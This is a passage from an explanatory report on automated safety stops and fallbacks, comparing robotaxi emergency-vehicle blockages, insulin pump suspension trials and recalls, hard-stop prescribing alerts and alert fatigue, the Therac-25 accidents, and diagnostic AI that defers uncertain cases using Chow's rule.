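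A fleet's better crash record could still outweigh the harm it does by blocking emergency vehicles. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet prevents 50 deaths or serious injuries a year but blocks 100 emergency vehicles for two minutes each. If every minute of delay adds a 0.5% chance of a death or serious injury, the blockages cause one a year. In that case the fleet prevents far more harm than it causes, and banning it would be a mistake.

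The reduction in crashes is a good reason to keep the cars on the road, but it doesn't address the concern of a fire chief who wants them out of the way. If Waymo can close an area to its cars faster, it can prevent blockages without giving up any of that reduction. A human driver with a perfect safety record can still be fined for obstructing an ambulance, and Koopman and Widen propose the same kind of constraint. A full comparison would also include how often human drivers block emergency vehicles, which crash data do not show.

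Making the cars less likely to stop would be a riskier solution. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Officers had to block it with their own vehicles. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

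## Insulin pumps that suspend delivery: halting tested in randomised trials

An insulin pump that stops delivering insulin because its user's blood glucose is low can restart by itself, usually within two hours, whereas a stopped robotaxi may block a street until somebody moves it. Researchers have also tested these pauses in delivery in randomised trials, which give much stronger evidence than incident reports.

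People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin because their immune system has destroyed the cells that produce it, so they have to take it for life. Going many hours without insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids called ketones. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, usually a level below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L).

Severely low blood sugar can cause a seizure or coma. Such episodes account for 4 to 10% of deaths among children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes (Urakami, 2020, *Severe Hypoglycemia*). Most severe lows happen at night, when sleep weakens the body's hormonal defences, and patients and their families miss about half of all night-time lows. Seizures can follow if a low lasts more than two to four hours, so a pump has time to respond.

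### Two rules for suspending insulin

A pump delivers rapid-acting insulin through a small tube under the skin. It supplies a steady background dose, and a larger dose at meals when the user requests one. A sensor worn on the body measures glucose every few minutes and sends the readings to the pump.

Under the older rule, threshold suspension, the pump stops insulin only when the sensor shows low glucose. Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka (2011), in *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, describe the first commercial version, Medtronic's Paradigm Veo. When the reading falls to a preset limit, the pump sounds an alarm. If the user does not respond, the background insulin stays off for up to two hours and then resumes at the programmed rate.

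Predictive suspension acts earlier. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G suspends insulin when the current glucose reading is less than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and the software predicts that glucose will be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes (Urakami, 2023, *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*). If the limit is 60 mg/dL, the pump stops insulin when glucose is below 130 mg/dL and predicted to be 80 mg/dL or less in 30 minutes.

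The pump resumes delivery after two hours at most, and can resume earlier if it predicts that glucose will rise above a set level. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* (Pinnaro and Tansey, 2021) reports that Basal-IQ, a rival system from the American company Tandem, can also resume as soon as the sensor reading starts to rise.

Prediction helps because insulin already under the skin keeps entering the blood after the pump stops. Elleri and colleagues put the delay in absorption at 30 to 100 minutes. They describe an early clinic test in which a 90-minute suspension prevented 56% of lows with a 30-minute forecast and 80% with a 45-minute forecast. Longer forecasts are also more prone to error, so the pump will sometimes withhold insulin when no low would have occurred.

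### The trials of 2013

*Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1* (Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues, 2023) includes 11 studies of the two rules, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. The two best-known trials, both from 2013, tested threshold suspension.

*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) reports a trial of 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had at least two episodes of low blood sugar at night during a two-week run-in. Everyone then used a pump and a sensor for three months, but only 121 had pumps that could suspend insulin. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of suspending insulin, separately from any benefit of wearing a sensor.

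The suspension group averaged 1.5 night-time lows a week, against 2.2 in the control group. A measure combining the depth and duration of the lows was 37.5% lower, and the share of night-time readings below 50 mg/dL fell by 57%. Suspending insulin did not noticeably raise average glucose. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the average over two to three months, barely changed in either group.

All four episodes of severe hypoglycaemia in the trial occurred in the control group. This is encouraging but weak evidence that suspending insulin prevents them, because all four would occur in the control group about 7% of the time even if suspension had no effect.

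The pumps suspended insulin about twice a day per person. More than half of these suspensions lasted less than five minutes, presumably because users responded to the alarm. A typical user had a full two-hour suspension at night about once a week. Bergenstal and colleagues analysed 1,438 of these.

| Sensor glucose | When insulin resumed | Two hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 33.1% | 3.9% |
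| 70 to 200 mg/dL | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| Above 200 mg/dL | 2.2% | 26.0% |

A third of users still had low glucose after two hours without background insulin, so a much shorter limit on suspension would have restarted delivery too early for many of them. After another two hours, a quarter had high glucose. Some had probably also eaten to treat their low glucose, but the trial did not record this.

The suspensions may have had a small drawback. Participants were supposed to test their blood for ketones when their glucose went above 300 mg/dL or they had symptoms. The suspension group did 340 tests because of high glucose, and the control group did 242. About 30 tests in the suspension group showed raised ketones, compared with 17 in the control group. A few people who tested often could account for much of this difference, and average ketone levels were similar in the two groups.

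Nobody developed ketoacidosis, but 121 people using suspension for three months adds up to only about 30 years of use. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as one case per ten years of use. Medtronic, which made the pumps, sponsored the trial and helped analyse the data.

The other trial appeared in JAMA and followed 95 people in Australia for six months. It counted episodes of low blood sugar that caused a seizure or coma or required someone else's help, which matter more to patients than sensor readings do. After adjusting for the groups' different starting points, the researchers estimated 9.5 such events per 100 patient-months with suspension and 34.2 with an ordinary pump.

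The adjustment is important because the suspension group started with about six times as many events. Its events fell from 175 to 35, while the ordinary-pump group's fell from 28 to 16, so the suspension group still had more events at the end despite being slightly smaller. Some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean, since people who have had an unusually bad period tend to do better afterwards whatever their treatment. The comparison group also had no sensors, so sensor alarms could explain part of the difference. As in the American trial, HbA1c did not change and nobody developed ketoacidosis.

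The two trials complement each other. The Australian trial counted serious events but could not separate the effect of suspension from that of the sensor. The American trial did isolate the effect of suspension, though it relied mainly on sensor readings.

### Predictive suspension and automated delivery

Later trials support the same conclusion. In a six-month trial that Urakami describes, people with predictive suspension spent 1.5% of their time with glucose below 63 mg/dL, or about 22 minutes a day, while people with a pump and sensor alone spent 2.6%, or about 37 minutes. The two groups had started at similar levels.

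People with the most low-glucose episodes seem to benefit most from predictive suspension. In *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension*, Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) examined SMILE, a trial in adults at high risk of severe lows. Predictive suspension and a sensor together reduced low-glucose episodes by 73% and severe ones by 83.3%, compared with a pump alone. Habteab and colleagues calculated that someone who started with four episodes a week would end up with about one. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates this pattern, but it cannot explain the whole benefit, because the control group as a whole did not improve.

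Jacobsen and colleagues found that every trial with low glucose as its main outcome reported a significant improvement. They also list several weaknesses. The studies lasted from two weeks to 12 months, and participants came from a narrow range of backgrounds. Device makers funded five of the 11 studies and gave equipment or other support to three more. Three of the 11 re-analysed earlier trials, so there are fewer than 11 independent results.

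In newer hybrid closed-loop systems, software raises and lowers the background insulin throughout the day, but the user still has to enter meals. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, suspends insulin if it predicts a glucose level below 70 mg/dL within 30 minutes, and gives extra insulin if it predicts one above 180.

Most of the additional benefit of closed-loop delivery comes from treating high glucose. Urakami describes a 16-week trial in children aged 6 to 13. Children using a closed loop spent 67% of their time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 55% for those using a pump and sensor without one, a difference of almost three hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was similar, at 1.6% and 1.8% respectively. Jacobsen and colleagues list a New Zealand trial of 60 people in which automated delivery kept glucose in range for longer than predictive suspension.

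Suspending delivery is now one of several ways a pump can respond to falling glucose. A closed-loop system can often reduce the dose early enough to avoid a full stop, much as a car that slows early may not need to brake hard.

### Why a short suspension works

A person with type 1 diabetes can usually tolerate a short break in background insulin, because insulin from earlier doses is still working. The early studies that Elleri and colleagues reviewed found only mild rises in glucose and minimal ketones after temporary suspensions. Severely low glucose can cause lasting harm within hours, so stopping delivery is usually safer than continuing it.

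The pump's sensor also measures glucose, which is very close to the harm itself, and reducing insulin is a direct remedy when glucose is low. A robotaxi's sensors, by contrast, may show that the car is safely stationary but not that it is delaying an ambulance.

The time limit on suspension protects a user who does not respond. If a sleeping person misses the alarm, the pump eventually resumes insulin delivery without waiting for a remote assistant. Resuming is a sensible default once the low blood sugar has probably passed, because the danger of withholding insulin grows with time. Automatic restarting would be dangerous for a car that might have someone underneath it.

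Nearly all the consequences also fall on the person wearing the pump, who can choose the low limit with a clinician. One person's suspension does not lengthen anyone else's, so a small trial is a much better guide to widespread use for pumps than for robotaxis.

### Pumps that stop and do not restart

A device fault can stop a pump for much longer than two hours. Pumps use only rapid-acting insulin, so users have no long-acting dose to fall back on. Pinnaro and Tansey note that recent studies have not found significantly more ketoacidosis among pump users than among people who inject insulin, although the risk of bias in those studies limits this conclusion.

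The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given its most serious recall classification to several recent faults. The figures below for the phone app come from Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*, and those for the blockage alarms from Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The other figures come from the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* and two FDA notices, both titled *Insulin Pump Correction*, one for Tandem's t:slim X2 and one for the smaller Tandem Mobi.

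| Device and year of warning | Fault | Effect | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app for the t:slim X2, 2024 | App repeatedly crashes and restarts | Drains the pump's battery, which can shut it down | 224 injuries |
| t:slim X2, 2025 | Faulty speaker wiring | Pump stops working and needs replacing | 59 injuries, no deaths |
| Mobi, 2025 | Software wrongly detects a failed vibration motor | Insulin stops and the pump loses contact with the sensor | 4 serious injuries, no deaths |
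| Mobi, 2026 | Software wrongly detects a blocked tube | Insulin stops until the user restarts it | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths |
| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, 2025 | Readings lower than true glucose | Users may skip or delay insulin | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths |

Companies associated these injuries with each fault, but the reports do not prove that the faults caused them. The totals are also a poor guide to relative risk, because the recalls cover very different numbers of devices over different periods.

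The speaker and vibration faults affected parts that only alert the user and do not deliver insulin. Stopping the pump makes some sense, since a pump that cannot raise an alarm may not warn of a blockage or an empty cartridge. But a pump with a working speaker and a broken vibration motor can still sound an alarm. Continuing the background insulin while telling the user to arrange a replacement would often be safer than stopping it, especially overnight.

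Tandem's planned update for the speaker fault includes earlier detection and persistent vibration alerts. These should help users notice that the pump has stopped, but might not keep insulin flowing. The FDA told users of both pumps to have another way of taking insulin ready. The fallback therefore depends on someone noticing the alarm and having supplies to hand, and for a sleeping child that person may be a parent in another room.

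The choice is harder with blockage alarms. Suspending delivery does little harm if the tube is blocked, because the insulin was not getting through anyway, but if the alarm is false, it causes the interruption that the alarm is meant to warn about. According to Newsroom America, the Mobi's insulin then stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery, so this suspension lacks the time limit that makes low-glucose suspension fairly safe.

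An automatic restart would protect users from false alarms, but after a real blockage the pump might appear to be working while delivering nothing. The pump could instead try once, briefly, to resume, check the pressure again and keep the alarm sounding until the user responded. Tandem recalled some of the pumps and gave users of the rest new instructions.

Making the pump less sensitive to faults would carry its own risk, as a 2026 warning about another brand suggests. Insulet found that some of its Omnipod patch pumps could have a small tear in the tube that let insulin leak out. Users might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, but some would notice nothing. The company reported 24 serious events linked to high glucose, including ketoacidosis, and no deaths. If the pump had sounded an alarm and stopped, these users would at least have known that they needed another source of insulin.

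Connected software can make a pump stop in new ways. A crashing phone app drained the battery of Tandem's t:slim X2 through excessive Bluetooth communication, although the pump itself was not faulty. The FDA said some users might still have the problem after Tandem's first update, and the company released another in August 2024.

### When the sensor reads falsely low

A sensor that reads too low can cause harm even when the pump works as designed. Small errors matter little. The sensors in Bergenstal and colleagues' trial had an average error of 13.6%, and a sensor reading low by that amount would show a true glucose level of 81 mg/dL as 70. Suspending insulin for a while at 81 is unlikely to hurt anyone. But if the true level is 250 and the sensor shows 65, the pump suspends insulin when the person needs more of it.

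HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that the Abbott recall covered about 3 million sensors and that none of the deaths known at the time had happened in the United States. The FDA's notice describes people who trusted a false reading and skipped insulin or ate too much. A pump that suspended insulin on the same reading could similarly withhold needed insulin, without the user's approval. Some people connect these sensors to insulin-delivery devices, but the FDA did not report how many of those injured had done so.

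The deaths may partly reflect the size of the recall, since the false vibration-motor fault affected only about 17,700 pumps, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*. False readings are also harder to notice, because a falsely low number looks like any other low number, while a pump that stops because of a fault normally raises an alarm.

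The two-hour limit restricts the harm from a single false reading. It protects less well against a sensor that stays wrong for long, because the pump may suspend again after it resumes. The best check is a finger-prick blood test, which the FDA recommends when a reading does not match the user's symptoms. A sleeping user cannot make that comparison, so designers have to limit how much insulin the pump can withhold over a whole night as well as during each suspension.

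### When automation hands back control

Automated insulin systems can also stop adjusting the dose if the sensor fails or loses contact with the pump, because the software no longer has the glucose readings it needs. The pump can usually keep delivering a preset background dose, but the user has to watch for high and low blood sugar and correct it. For vehicles, this would be called a fail-degraded response.

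It gives users much more time than the ten seconds a level 3 car must allow its driver. Hybrid systems also keep users in practice, because users still enter their meals and often decide on doses. But an exit from automation at night can remove the protection against low blood sugar when the user is least able to replace it, and frequent exits can make people give up on automation.

Pinnaro and Tansey report that people using Medtronic's 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop system to win FDA approval, spent significantly less time in automatic mode as their first year went on, and that sensor problems were a main reason. By contrast, Control-IQ users still had automation on for a median of more than 90% of the time after a year. These figures come from different groups of users, so the difference between the systems may not be due to their designs. Still, the figures suggest that trials lasting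 a few months can overestimate the long-term benefit of a system that often returns control to its users.

Under IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop medical devices, a device enters a "fallback mode" when automatic control fails or someone interrupts it. Manufacturers must plan for this mode and make sure that switching to it does not create an unacceptable risk. The standard covers many kinds of treatment, so it does not prescribe a single fallback.

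For an insulin pump, the best fallback depends on the fault and on the user's last reliable glucose reading. If the sensor fails while glucose is normal, a preset background dose is usually safer than no insulin. If the sensor fails just after glucose has fallen rapidly, it may be better for the pump to suspend delivery briefly and then return automatically to the preset dose. A pump that might be delivering too much insulin should stop, stay stopped, and sound an alarm loud enough to wake someone who can give injections.

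## Prescribing alerts that block the order

When hospital software blocks a prescription, the order stays blocked until somebody acts, and the patient may go without the drug for days. An insulin pump that has suspended delivery, by contrast, can resume by itself.

Clinicians in nearly all American hospitals order drugs on a computer, which compares each order with the patient's allergies, test results and other medicines. A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can dismiss, usually by giving a reason. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the order or lets it through only if a third party overrides the block. That person is often a pharmacist.

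Prescribers can dismiss a soft stop in a few seconds, and it may achieve nothing. A hard stop is much harder to ignore, but it also delays treatment for patients who need the drug despite the risk.

### The Philadelphia trial

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination. Brian Strom and colleagues therefore tested a near-hard stop in a randomised trial published in 2010.

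*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the alert worked. If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the order did not go through, and a window appeared with the message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first, and those who urgently needed to order the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy. They could also get past the block by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. Clinicians did this only seven times.

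The trial began on 9 August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. The researchers analysed 1,971 of 1,981 eligible clinicians (1,872 resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners), according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. Half got the new alert, and the other half continued to get phone calls from pharmacists. For this control group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared.

| | Near-hard stop | Phone call from a pharmacist |
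|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

With the near-hard stop, the share of orders that clinicians re-entered roughly halved, from 86.5% to 42.8%. After adjustment for clinician type and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of reordering were 88% lower (95% confidence interval, 67% to about 96% lower). The percentage drop in the odds is larger than the drop in the share because reordering was common.

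The ten-minute window may also have favoured the alert, since a pharmacist might not have phoned by then. The alert worked best in the first three months and became steadily less effective after that, though the two groups still differed at the end.

The researchers checked each month for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and found four in total. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

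The hospital's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would help that it questioned whether it was right to withhold it from the control group. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers monitored it monthly. After seeing the four cases, the board decided that the alert was the problem and ended the trial on 13 February 2007, after six months instead of the planned seven.

### Did the alert do more harm than good?

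Four patients out of 52 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 19%. That is a high rate of disrupted treatment for a safety measure. But the researchers did not check how many patients in either group bled after taking both drugs, so the trial measured only the harm of blocking the order.

The alert raised the share of dropped orders by 44 percentage points. If it had the same effect per patient as per order, it kept about 23 of the 52 patients from taking the two drugs together, or roughly six for every patient whose treatment it disrupted. By this rough estimate, the alert did more good than harm if disrupting a treatment was, on average, less than six times as harmful as taking the combination. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The board's decision was still reasonable, because it had evidence that the alert caused delays but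 none that it prevented bleeding.

A better design might have kept most of the benefit. If the software had sent every blocked order to a pharmacist who had to phone the clinician within an hour, a patient who needed the drug might have waited an hour instead of three days. This would work only if pharmacists had time to make the calls. About one alert a day (194 in six months) seems manageable, but a hospital that blocked hundreds of drug combinations could create a queue like Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout.

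Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*. His example of a good use was blocking an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, when the patient is pregnant. Delaying acne treatment does little harm, but a delay in preventing a clot or treating an infection can be dangerous.

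### Better prescribing, less certain benefits for patients

Later reviews have found that alerts change what clinicians order more reliably than they improve patients' health. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, including blocks on both tests and drugs. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care found an improvement, such as fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Only half of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit, such as fewer preventable blood clots in trauma patients.

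Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Three favoured the hard stop and the fourth found no difference, but none compared how often patients were harmed.

Some clinicians found ways around the blocks. In one hospital, they avoided a form for chemotherapy notes because they could not continue without stating the aim of the treatment. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered a block. A false value in a patient's record can mislead anyone who reads it later, so a hard stop can create a new hazard even when it appears to be working.

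*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Prescribing improved in 58 of them. Improvements were less common in the randomised trials, which provide stronger evidence, than in the other studies (eight of 13, compared with 50 of 56). Only 11 studies measured patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. Three of the 11 were randomised trials, of which two found a benefit and the third was the Philadelphia trial.

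A US government review, AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, rated the evidence that alerts reduce prescribing errors as moderate and the evidence that they reduce harm from drugs as low. Even the evidence on errors is imprecise. In one analysis the review cites, the odds of an error were 26% lower with computerised ordering and alerts than with paper, but the confidence interval ran from 69% lower to 79% higher. The evidence for improving alerts is clearer than the evidence for having them. In the same analysis, the odds of an error were 15% lower with improved alerts than with standard ones, with an interval from 3% to 26% lower.

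AHRQ also found that researchers usually measured the benefits and harms of alerts in different studies, which makes the net effect hard to estimate.

### Why clinicians stop reading the warnings

AHRQ cites an estimate that 1.7% of prescriptions from American pharmacies contain an error, but only about 0.1% contain a clinically important one. Because serious errors are so rare, most alerts will be false alarms even if the software is accurate, as with needless braking in self-driving cars. Clinicians who dismiss false alarms all day may dismiss a serious alert out of habit, a problem known as alert fatigue.

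*Subgroup Discovery to Identify Determinants of Influence on CDSS Medication Alert Handling* (Raven, Medlock and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 review in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts.

Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where the software issued 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had at least one. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

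Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52%, they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely. The lower figure is safer, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have been what caused the reaction.

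The same data could also reflect habit, since a patient may have received the drug again because someone had ignored the previous alert. The reasons that prescribers enter do not show which explanation is right. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors at the hospital said in informal discussions that they often expected the alerts and picked a meaningless reason. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, notes that prescribers judged most of their allergy overrides appropriate, but this is also weak evidence because it relies on prescribers' own accounts. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

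### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation. When the machine detected certain problems, it paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, for "proceed". The machine required a full reset only after five pauses.

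Operators were used to these pauses, which happened often and had rarely hurt anyone. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days. The machine displayed little more than a short code such as "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain.

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, as was normal practice, and the same thing happened. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended the treatment. A technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. In Tyler, Texas, the following March, the display showed that a patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed P, and a second beam hit him as he was trying to get up. He died from the overdose five months later.

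Software errors were among the causes, and the manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards that earlier models used to prevent such overdoses. Pausing could not undo the first beam, but it could have prevented later ones if the operators had known something was seriously wrong, and the display gave them a false reason to continue. Making the machine harder to restart would have helped, though operators facing 40 unexplained pauses a day would probably have found a quick way through that step too.

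### Showing fewer alerts

The most direct way to reduce alert fatigue is to show fewer alerts. In a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations reduced the use of those combinations by 12%, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. Bell and colleagues report that patients also spent less time in intensive care. Experts can choose which alerts to keep in a trial like this, but reviewing thousands of rules by hand is slow.

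Machine learning can help find the alerts that people ignore. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of data to predict when users would dismiss an alert, then analyzed how it made those predictions to suggest changes to the alert rules (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams*, 2024). Of 1,727 suggestions, 96 matched changes that staff later made by hand or practices that clinicians endorsed. Those 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts (Medical Xpress, 2024).

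The human check was important because a model that predicts which alerts prescribers will dismiss can reproduce their bad habits as well as their good judgement. If prescribers override 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening allergies, a filter trained only on their behaviour would silence those alerts too.

Newer systems reportedly reduce alerts further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a comparison at Sheba Medical Center in Israel between MedAware, a machine-learning system, and the centre's older rule-based alerts. MedAware reportedly produced close to 100 times fewer alerts, and these were five times more clinically relevant. If "five times more relevant" refers to the share of alerts that were relevant, MedAware gave only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts. Some of the missing ones may have been duplicates or warnings that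 doctors would have ignored. MedAware also finds problems that rules miss. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. But the published comparison does not count the dangerous prescriptions that only the old rules would have caught.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MedGuard system issued alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts. This is far above the acceptance rate for allergy alerts in Birmingham, although the alerts were of a different kind. The study had no comparison group, and its authors' listed affiliations include a company, AESOP Technology.

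A system that works well in one hospital may do worse in another. AHRQ PSNet's *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024) summarises a review in which every study reported fewer inappropriate alerts, but none had tested its system on outside data. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, published in September 2026, reports such a test. Reviewers rated 86.4% of the system's alerts as useful in the internal test, but only 26.5% at a second hospital. Almost all the alerts at the second hospital were technically correct, so few of the low ratings were due to errors.

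None of these three evaluations of newer systems reports how many important warnings the software failed to give. Hospitals could find out by running the old rules in the background and asking pharmacists to review a large sample of the alerts the new system silenced. If pharmacists checked 300 silenced alerts and found none that mattered, up to 1% of all silenced alerts could still be important, at the 95% confidence level. At the Birmingham hospital, suppressing 52% of allergy alerts would silence about 53,000 a year, and 1% of those would be about 530 important warnings a year.

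## Diagnostic AI that passes uncertain cases to a clinician

Diagnostic software that abstains leaves the decision to a clinician, whereas a prescribing alert interrupts a clinician who has already decided. Not all diagnostic software can abstain. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Belgian radiologist's complaint that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

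### Setting the threshold

A diagnostic model might examine a photograph of a patient's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It gives the photograph a score, such as a 90% chance of disease, and then estimates how uncertain that score is. The simplest estimate uses the score itself, since 90% is closer to certainty than 55%. Another method runs several separately trained models and measures how much they disagree. If the uncertainty is below a set threshold, the software answers. Otherwise, it passes the case to a clinician.

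The usual way to choose the threshold is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, *L* the harm from a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a referral, including the clinician's time and the patient's wait. Answering costs *p × L* on average, and deferring costs *R*. The model should therefore defer when

*p × L > R*, or equivalently *p > R / L*

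If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the model should defer whenever its chance of error exceeds 1/20, or 5%. At exactly 5%, deferring and answering are equally bad on average, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes for the general case.

For a disease that is either present or absent, the software reports disease if the probability is above 95%, reports no disease if it is below 5%, and defers everything in between to a clinician. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model can follow this rule as long as it places each case on the correct side of both limits. If it estimates 96% when the true probability is 99%, the report is the same.

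The calculation so far assumes that the clinician never makes a mistake. If the clinician errs on a share *h* of the referred cases, the expected loss from deferring is *R + h × L*, and the limit rises to *R / L + h*. With an error rate of 3%, the limit is 5% + 3% = 8%. The table gives the expected losses, counting the loss from one referral as one unit.

| Model's chance of error | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring to a clinician who is always right | Cost of deferring to a clinician who errs on 3% of cases |
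|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

At 6%, the model should defer to a perfect clinician but answer by itself if the clinician is the fallible one.

The 3% must be the clinician's error rate on the referred cases, which are likely to be harder than average. If a type of blurred image misleads clinicians 15% of the time, the limit for those images is 20%. The cost of referral also varies, since a specialist may be down the corridor or a day's journey away. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost depends on the case.

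The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, but missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a missed disease is as bad as 100 referrals and a false alarm is as bad as five. If the clinician makes no errors, the software should rule out disease only if its probability is below 1%, but could report disease if the probability is above 80%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the model's probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if these probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. A model that estimates a 4% chance of error when the true chance is 15% will answer cases it should defer.

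### An endoscopy model on unfamiliar images

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, tested abstention on images that differed from the model's training images. The model classified pictures of the digestive tract, taken through an endoscope (a thin tube with a camera), as either normal or showing polyps, inflammation or other disease. Five neural networks each scored every image. The researchers averaged the scores and measured how close the average was to an even split between normal and abnormal.

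When they randomly split the images into training and test sets, the model was about 97% accurate. Accuracy fell to 68.3% when they trained it on 837 images of one resolution and tested it on 5,909 images of other resolutions. Resolution was probably not the only cause, because the second training set was small and images of different resolutions may have come from different equipment or parts of the body.

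Abstention appeared to repair much of the damage. When the model answered only the 25% of cases it was most certain about, accuracy rose to 85.2%. Specificity, the share of normal images it correctly called normal, rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. But sensitivity, the share of abnormal images it detected, rose only from 46.1% to 61.1%. (Elsewhere the study gives 87.4% and 41.7% as the specificity and sensitivity for all images, which does not change the pattern.)

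These percentages make it possible to work out roughly what happened to the 1,477 images that the model answered.

| Model's answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 940 | about 200 |
| Abnormal | about 320 | about 15 |

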